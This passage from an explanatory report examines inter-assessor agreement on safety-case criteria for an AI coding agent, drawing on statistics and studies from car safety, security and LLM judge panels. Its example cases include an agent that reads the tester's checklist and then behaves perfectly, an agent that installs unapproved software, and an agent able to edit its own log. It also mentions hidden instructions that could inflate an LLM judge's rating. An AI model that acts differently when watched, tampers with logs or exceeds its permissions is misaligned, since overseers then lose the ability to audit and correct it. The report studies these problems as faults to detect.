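| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

On Landis and Koch's scale, the two assessors' kappa of 0.29 is "fair", and their AC1 would be "almost perfect" if the same labels were applied to it. Landis and Koch presented the scale in an article on statistical methods, with an example from clinical diagnosis, and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary. They did not base the labels on the harm that disagreement causes.

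Researchers commonly require an alpha of at least 0.80, and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers classify texts and then look for patterns in the results. Krippendorff observed in 1980 that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. This is a good reason to want reliable data in content analysis, but it doesn't help a company decide how many failed controls it can tolerate missing.

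*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. Naik and colleagues at first labelled any capability with an alpha below 0.667 "experimental". For capabilities that can hold down an agent's overall level, they now plan to base the label on specific agreement on a shortfall. When they tried this out, they applied the same conventional cut-off of 0.667 to the new statistic.

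### Why one safety case has too few claims

The assessors' kappa is estimated from only 100 claims. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.65, so their agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to substantial. Their agreement on failures is no more certain, because the second assessor confirmed two of the first assessor's six "insufficient" verdicts, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion is 4% to 78%.

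Some published intervals are too narrow. Lewis and Sauro calculate theirs with a standard error that is correct only if the true kappa is zero. For the 100 claims, their method would give an interval of 0.09 to 0.49, which wrongly appears to rule out chance agreement.

With the same mix of verdicts, the company would need about 1,300 claims to estimate kappa to within 0.1. A single safety case has far fewer claims that assessors can usefully grade. METR graded 16 in the longest of its three reviews of Anthropic. If each assessor fails 6% of claims, each would fail about one claim out of 16. If both passed every claim, chance agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

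Verdicts within a safety case are also correlated. An assessor who distrusts the agent's logs will probably fail every claim that relies on them, so five such failures are closer to one disagreement than to five. Naik and colleagues allowed for this by treating each agent, with all its ratings, as a single unit when they calculated their intervals.

More claims won't solve the problem if only two people judge them. In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet points out that methods at the time accounted for the choice of items but not for the choice of raters. The interval of −0.07 to 0.65 describes how these two assessors would agree on other claims, and a different pair might agree much more or much less.

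### A study for the coding agent

The software company could get enough ratings by asking assessors to judge many short case files about the same few claims. Suppose it selects eight claims, two for each of the four abilities that make up control. For each claim, it writes 30 files containing the kind of evidence a safety case would include, such as drill records, logs and staff interviews. Three assessors judge each file, chosen at random from six who did not help write the criteria. Each assessor judges 120 files, which takes about 30 hours at 15 minutes per file.

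For each claim, ten files describe controls that clearly work, ten describe controls that clearly fail, and ten are deliberately borderline. The clear files show whether assessors are paying attention and have understood the task. The borderline ones show where the wording is loose, and the company can draw them from cases that have already caused trouble:

- The agent stops after five seconds, but a job it launched runs for another ten minutes.
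- The agent installs unapproved software and removes it a minute later.
- A reviewer approves 40 changes in an hour and can explain only some of them.
- The agent finds the tester's checklist, reads it and then behaves perfectly.

The assessors begin with practice files whose results don't count. Haley, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Fallibility*, did something similar in a study of how people mark students' homework, discarding each marker's first ten marks on every question. The assessors then judge their files alone, without seeing anyone else's ratings, including any from a language model. For each file they record:

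1. a verdict of "sufficient", "insufficient" or "cannot tell"
2. the probability that the claim is true
3. the piece of evidence that mattered most
4. how they interpreted any unclear word
5. any defeaters they would raise

"Cannot tell" has to count as a separate verdict, so that difficult files don't disappear from the results. The assessors discuss the files only after submitting everything. If they then change their minds, the company records the new verdicts separately. It measures agreement on the original verdicts, because agreement after the discussion might reflect how persuasive one assessor was.

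Comparing the lists of defeaters requires another measure, because nobody can count the defeaters that both assessors overlooked. Lewis and Sauro recommend "any-2 agreement" for such lists, which is the number of items both people found divided by the number that at least one of them found. In one of their examples, two evaluators found 14 and 17 problems with a product. They found 21 different problems in total and had 10 in common, so their agreement was 48%. Two assessors could reach the same verdict on every file and still score low on this measure, which would mean they had different reasons.

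The company should report the results for each claim, because an average can hide a bad criterion. Haley and colleagues found that average AC1 ranged from 0.15 on one homework question to 0.97 on another. They also compared every pair of markers, which showed that on several questions one person was responsible for the worst disagreements. For the coding agent, the results for two of the eight claims might look like this:

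| Claim | Files that all three assessors failed | Files that two failed | Files that one failed | Files that none failed | Raw agreement | Agreement on "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can halt the agent and its jobs within 60 seconds of an alert | 10 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Staff can find out what the agent did | 5 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Before the study, the company sets a rule for revising criteria. For example, it might revise any criterion whose specific agreement on "insufficient" is below 0.8. At 0.8, when one assessor judges a file insufficient, a second assessor would disagree one time in five. The company can decide whether that rate is acceptable, which is harder to do with a kappa of 0.6. With only 30 files per claim, an adequate criterion may sometimes score below the threshold by chance, but an unnecessary revision does much less harm than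 an unreliable criterion.

The halting claim passes and the auditing claim does not. The company can then use the assessors' reasons to decide what to change. If some accepted a complete log while others wanted proof that somebody could understand it, the company has to choose a meaning. It might require that an uninvolved engineer can explain any merged change from the logs within an hour. If the assessors interpreted the claim the same way but disagreed about how far to trust the logs, a new definition would not help, and the company should specify better evidence. If one assessor missed a page, the criterion can stay as it is.

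A revision can also improve agreement by making the claim trivial. Assessors would all agree on whether a log exists, but staff cannot audit the agent using a log that nobody can understand. Measuring agreement is not enough to detect this problem, because agreement shows consistency, not correctness. The company could include some files based on staged incidents in which it knows whether the controls worked, and check the assessors' verdicts against what happened.

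It should then test the revised criterion on new files with new assessors, because the original six have already discussed the difficult cases. The new files need the same proportions of clear and borderline cases, because a change in the mix could raise agreement even if the wording is no better. Until the criterion passes, two assessors should judge that claim in the real safety case, and the claim should fail if either assessor fails it.

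## Whether sharper criteria make assessors agree

Supporters of numerical thresholds and supporters of structured arguments both expect assessors to agree more once the company has defined its terms. To test this, researchers would have to show assessors the same evidence under a vague criterion and under a precise one, then compare how well they agreed. Most of the available studies give everyone a single set of criteria, so they can show that a criterion works badly but not that a sharper one would work better.

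### Rules for rating car hazards

Car-safety engineers have come close to testing whether sharper criteria make assessors agree. Under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, experts rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. A table converts the three ratings into one of five levels (QM, A, B, C or D), and level D requires the most rigorous development work.

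Controllability closely resembles the coding agent's requirement. The standard defines it by whether people can gain "sufficient control of the hazardous event" to avoid harm. An event is "normally controllable" if at least 90% of drivers or other people on the road can usually avoid harm, and "simply controllable" if at least 99% can. But experts get little help estimating that percentage for a new vehicle, so each relies on their own idea of how people would react.

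*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested whether rules would make the ratings more consistent. Twelve people with experience of car-safety assessments formed three groups of four and rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist in one event and brakes when it shouldn't in the other.

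Each group discussed the events and agreed on ratings in four rounds of 25 minutes. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for severity and controllability. The severity rules used the type of obstacle and the speeds involved. If the pod hit a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, for example, the severity was S1 below 11 km/h, S2 up to 16 km/h and S3, the most serious rating, above that. The controllability rules used braking strength, distance, time to collision and speed. The groups swapped members after the first and third rounds but kept their moderators.

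| Round | Rules provided | Levels for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Levels for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The paper's abstract reports that the rules reduced variation, but only the last result in the table clearly supports this. In round 3, the three groups, which had partly agreed a round earlier, gave three different levels for each event. All three had rated the collision's severity S3 without the rules, but with the rules two chose S2 and one chose S3. Controllability ratings also varied more for both events once the experts had the rules.

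In round 4, the groups agreed on the level but not on the ratings behind it. Two groups rated the severity of unintended braking S1 and the third rated it S2. Under the standard's table, any exposure and controllability ratings that produce level A with S1 produce level B with S2, so the groups must also have disagreed about exposure or controllability, and their differences cancelled out.

The experiment also had no group that continued without rules. By round 4, the experts had discussed the same two events three times and carried arguments from one table to another, so they might have converged anyway.

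The experts' comments help explain why the rules had so little effect. To save time, the researchers had shortened the rules and left out the type of collision, so the experts made their own assumptions about it. Two groups thought the rules made the process more objective but wanted examples and more context. The third disagreed, because people could interpret the rules and their parameters in different ways. A rule based on speed produces agreement only if everyone assumes the same speed for the pod. Similarly, two assessors applying the coding agent's 60-second limit could reach different verdicts if one imagines an agent with one job running and the other imagines 50.

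The experiment also didn't test whether the rules were right. Under the rules, a pod with strong brakes that is less than six metres and less than one second from an obstacle is rated harder to control below 11 km/h than at 11 to 16 km/h. The paper doesn't explain why, and the researchers had told the experts not to question the rules' validity. Khastgir and colleagues plan to study validity later and to keep revising the rules until the ratings fully converge. If they check only for convergence, experts could agree on a wrong rating.

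### Clearer descriptions and better guidelines

Assessors may also disagree because they read the same description differently. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg kept the rating scales the same and changed how they described the threats. Fourteen researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated 23 threats to a fictional financial company's new payment software. One questionnaire described each threat in ordinary sentences. The other used a table with fields such as who would cause the threat, what weakness they would use and what would happen to the company. Everyone completed both questionnaires, one to two weeks apart, and half started with each.

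The tables did not improve agreement overall. These are the 95% intervals for the intraclass correlation of a single rater:

| Rating | Threats described in sentences | Threats described in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Probability | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.22 |

The sentences did slightly better on both ratings, but the intervals overlap too much to show a real difference. The tables also did not make the raters more certain or reduce their effort.

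The rows show that putting percentages on a scale doesn't guarantee agreement. Raters agreed much less on probability, which had five percentage bands from below 1% to above 50%, than on severity, which was simply rated from 1 to 5. This is partly statistical, because 79% of the probability ratings were at 5% or below, which lowers the correlation. But percentage bands also help little when raters have no good way to estimate the percentage, as with controllability in cars.

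The tables may have helped the three participants who rated their own expertise most highly. Their interval for severity was 0.42 to 0.81, compared with 0.14 to 0.45 for the other eleven, on a version of the correlation that ignores whether one rater is consistently harsher than another. The two groups had similar results with sentences. Three people are too few to be conclusive, and Karlzén and colleagues caution that people often misjudge their own expertise. If the result holds up, it would suggest that a structured safety case helps specialist assessors more than it helps a board.

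Better guidelines for using a checklist may have improved agreement in another field. *Can We Evaluate the Quality of Software Engineering Experiments?* (Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues, 2010) cites research by Rowe and others on reviewers of conference abstracts. After the guidelines were revised in response to criticism, the intraclass correlation for the total score with three reviewers rose from 0.36 to 0.49. The research covered four years of submissions, so the abstracts presumably changed too. The reviewers agreed less on subjective criteria than on objective ones.

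### Pooling verdicts and discussing them

Using more assessors can also make a verdict more repeatable. US intelligence agencies have written standards for their analysts' reports, covering matters such as sources, uncertainty and clear argument. A detailed rubric describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of the criteria. In an experiment, fifteen people experienced in marking essays spent two hours discussing practice reports, until they seemed to interpret the criteria the same way. They then applied eight of the criteria to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

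Despite the rubric and the training, the intraclass correlation for one rater's total score was only 0.37. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three, and 0.90 for all fifteen. Everyone used the same rubric, so these figures cannot show whether that rubric was better than a vaguer standard.

Averages are more reliable because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rater and the errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of:

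*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an *r* of 0.37, the formula gives 0.64 for three raters, close to the measured 0.61. It would take seven raters to reach 0.8.

Removing a bad criterion improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Without the criterion on visual information such as charts, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Six raters using the whole rubric reached 0.77. The raters also complained that some criteria combined several qualities, and that a report could earn credit for having a feature even if the feature was poor. A company could therefore look for criteria that confuse assessors before paying for more assessors.

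Averaging suits essay marks better than safety verdicts. Suppose two assessors put the probability that staff can audit the coding agent at 80%, and a third puts it at 20% after discovering that the agent can edit its own log. The average is 60%, but the company needs to investigate the log. Averaging reduces the influence of the one assessor who noticed something important, and it can't correct a mistake that all three made.

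In a discussion, the third assessor could tell the others about the log. Kitchenham and six other researchers, plus one further colleague, tried discussion after an unpleasant surprise. They had expected to find it easy to judge the quality of software engineering experiments, since all eight had long experience of the field. They scored four papers on nine questions, giving each a mark from 1 to 4 according to how many listed points the paper satisfied. Working alone, they agreed poorly. They then reread the papers, wrote down their reasons and agreed on joint scores in pairs:

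| Paper | Average kappa, working alone | Average kappa, joint scores | Median total, working alone | Median total, joint scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.65 | 16.5 | 16 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.48 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.63 | 27 | 26 |

Agreement rose sharply for papers A and D but hardly changed for the other two. Some of the improvement may come from rereading, because the reviewers had about 30 minutes per paper the first time and no time limit the second. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend more than two reviewers and a round of discussion when an accurate judgement is critical.

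The median totals barely changed. Discussion mostly brought outlying scores closer to what the group already thought. If all eight reviewers had missed the same flaw in paper D, their joint scores could have become just as consistent without anyone noticing the flaw.

The reviewers also gave each paper a single overall mark, which allows a rough comparison between one vague question and nine detailed ones. Papers B and D got the same overall mark, but B scored about three points higher on the detailed questions. Kitchenham and colleagues prefer the detailed questions for this reason. But nobody had an independent measure of the papers' quality, so that three-point gap might not reflect a real difference.

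### Assessors of AI systems

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) aimed to remove the assessor's discretion from as much of the process as possible. An assessor scores each of an AI project's security controls from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then calculate how feasible various attacks would be, so the same scores always give the same result. The researchers used an automated solver to check, for example, that stronger controls never make an attack look more feasible, and all 302 checks passed.

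People still have to assign the scores. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, using the same rubric and the same list of files that counted as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases, or 60%. Kappa was 0.41, and weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weights.

Huang and colleagues stress that the assessors were within one level of each other in 29 of the 30 cases, and infer that their differences would probably have little effect on the final results. The published scores are less reassuring, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor scored the control as missing and the other did not. In half of the 18 agreements, both scored the control as missing. Where at least one assessor found something, they gave the same score in only nine of 21 cases.

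The assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a control but no file showed that the project enforced it. For example, a project's documentation might mention scanning for security flaws, although no automated check blocks unscanned code. One assessor gave a project's scanning a 0 and the other a 2. When the evidence remained ambiguous, they settled on the lower score. This rule is cautious and produces a single verdict, but it doesn't make the assessors' judgements more alike. Huang and colleagues suggest specifying more precisely what evidence such controls require. In the coding agent's safety case, "staff review every change" could likewise mean that a policy requires review or that the system blocks unreviewed code from being merged, and the criterion should specify which.

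Human experts agreed more when they could compare an agent's action with descriptions written in advance. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 700 risky moments in recordings of phone use. For each moment, it describes a safe action, an unsafe action and what the agent could do without asking the user. In one, the user wants to download a song, but the download requires a paid subscription. Asking the user is safe and subscribing is unsafe. Anything that matches neither description counts as failing to do anything useful.

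Two experts independently labelled the agents' outputs and agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs (kappa 0.78) and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75). This is encouraging for criteria that name particular actions, such as the company's list of six consequential actions, because one would expect assessors to disagree most on borderline cases. But with only 40 borderline outputs, the exact 95% interval for agreement on them is wide, from 70% to 94%. The experts also didn't label the same outputs under a looser rule, so the result doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

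Agreement can also vary greatly between criteria in the same assessment. Naik and colleagues used panels of three language models, nearly all of them running Claude Sonnet 5.5, to rate 40 capabilities in 30 public agent projects. No human rated the projects. Within the main panel, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85 across all capabilities but below 0.667 for ten of them. The judges' agreement that a project fell short differed widely among four of the capabilities that matter most for safety:

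| Capability | What the agent must do | Agreement on a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Execution isolated | Run generated code in a sandbox or container | 0.88 |
| Consequential actions controlled | Wait for approval, or face limits that prevent serious harm | 0.82 |
| Untrusted input separated | Treat outside content as data and not as instructions | 0.42 |
| Failures surfaced | Report or handle errors, never silently ignore them | 0.25 |

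All four capabilities had written descriptions of each rating level, so a detailed rubric was not enough to make the judges agree. A likely reason for the difference is that some capabilities required judges to inspect more of the code. A sandbox may be visible in one part of the code, but an agent can ignore an error almost anywhere. A judge who has seen only some of the code has to guess whether a precise criterion such as "never" holds for the rest.

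### Assessors with different principles

Sharper wording helps less when assessors disagree about what they should protect. Mental-health experts, for example, have disagreed systematically about boundaries, with less agreement than expected by chance (alpha = −0.203). The experts held different principles, so a more exact definition might not have made them agree.

The coding agent's assessors could have a similar dispute. Suppose an engineer approves 40 changes in an hour after automated tests have passed, and the company can undo any of them within a minute. Two assessors agree on what happened and on what the words mean. One says control is insufficient because they believe a person must understand every change. The other says it is sufficient because they believe good tests and quick reversal protect customers better than tired reviewers do.

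The company could define an approval as "an engineer has read and can explain the whole change". Both assessors would then agree that the company fails, but the second would still think the criterion was wrong, so they would argue about the criterion instead of the verdict. This can be an improvement because the parties can have that argument before anyone knows the result, but somebody with authority still has to decide which principle to adopt.

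The studies of engineers contain hints of such differences. One group in Khastgir and colleagues' study reported that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently. In the study of security threats, less certain raters gave lower severity ratings when they read the descriptions in sentences. Karlzén and colleagues think this may reflect different attitudes to risk.

Averaging assessors' judgments reduces random errors, but it is a poor remedy when two assessors hold opposing principles, because the average may be a compromise that neither accepts. The company can instead look for a pattern in their disagreements. If one assessor fails every claim that relies on automated tests and the other passes them all, the company should ask them why before it rewrites the criteria.

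### Language models as reviewers

A company could cheaply run 50 language-model reviews of a safety argument overnight, but if one model produces them all, they may all make the same mistake. The formula for pooled ratings assumes independent errors, so it would predict an almost perfectly reliable average even then.

*AgentStripes* shows how verdicts can be unstable even when reviewers are consistent. Each panel saw only some of a project's files. A fresh panel that judged the same files gave 27 of the 30 projects the same overall level. Another comparison used a different panel and, for most projects, a different selection of files. Only 11 of 22 levels matched, which was no better than chance (kappa 0.09).

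A narrower test suggests that the selection of files was the main cause. For nine projects, Naik and colleagues put files whose names suggested a safeguard ahead of the files that run the agent. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, whereas two panels given the same files had differed on only six. The choice of files therefore affected the ratings more than the choice of panel did. In a safety case, the developer usually selects the evidence, so a panel of models could repeatedly agree on a verdict that a different selection would reverse.

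According to research that Naik and colleagues cite, models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other on some software tasks, but much less well on others. Models' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with test results. When models compared two candidates, they often changed their verdict if the order was switched. None of these tasks involved reviewing a safety argument, which also requires noticing what the developer left out.

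Some of a model's work is easy to check. The judges in *AgentStripes* had to quote the files that supported their ratings, and software confirmed that 99% of the main panel's 4,479 quotes were real. But nobody has yet measured whether the quotes support the ratings. Naik and colleagues have also not finished testing whether instructions hidden in a project could improve its rating. A developer that knew a model would review its safety case could try to influence the result in the same way.

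These weaknesses matter less if the model is used to look for problems, not to decide the verdict. For example, if it flags that the coding agent can edit the log that triggers alerts, an engineer can check this in a few minutes without relying on the model's judgment. If the claim is correct, the check has confirmed a real defeater. The company would still need human reviewers, because the model may miss problems.

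### How assessors can agree and be wrong

A 2026 safety case for AI that reviews tenders used agreement between reviewers as its acceptance criterion because nobody knew the correct verdicts. Such a test can expose a fault, since two reviewers who give opposite verdicts on the same bid cannot both be right if there is only one right verdict. But it cannot show that reviewers who agree are correct. If human reviewers unfairly favoured well-known companies, an AI system that learned to do the same would score better on this test than a fairer system.

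Shared training can have the same effect on people. Suppose the coding agent's control claim is false, and each of three assessors has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If they make mistakes independently, they all reach the same verdict 52% of the time. Now suppose they all learned from one checklist and always miss the same problems:

| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
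| Chance that one assessor misses the problem | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that all three agree | 52% | 100% |
| Chance that a majority wrongly passes the claim | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that all three wrongly pass the claim | 0.8% | 20% |

The three assessors now always agree, but none of them has become more accurate. The chance of a wrong majority verdict doubles, and the chance that all three miss the problem becomes 25 times as high. A company that relies on at least one assessor to report the problem loses most of the benefit of having three.

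Assessors can also share an incentive to choose a low rating. Khastgir and colleagues note that higher safety levels make cars more expensive to develop, so companies have a reason to prefer lower ones. A team from one company might agree on a rating that is too low because everyone knows what a higher one would cost. Discussing the rating would not remove that pressure, but bringing in an outside assessor might.

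Assessors can agree on a wrong conclusion when they apply a precise criterion. If assessors of phone agents only had to record whether an agent took an unsafe action, they could probably agree on nearly every case. AutoGLM 9B looks fairly safe by that measure, because it avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of the cases Tang and colleagues analysed, but it took the safe action in only 19.0%. In another 71.5% it did nothing useful, often because it pressed the wrong thing or left the page. A more capable agent with the same poor judgement could do much more harm, and assessors using this criterion would have no warning of that.

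The company can test for shared blind spots by giving assessors some cases with known faults, like the staged incidents suggested for its agreement study, and comparing which faults each assessor misses. Suppose two assessors each miss four of 20 equally difficult faults. If their mistakes are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they miss the same four, the second assessor has found nothing that the first did not, and the company should replace one of them with someone from a different background.
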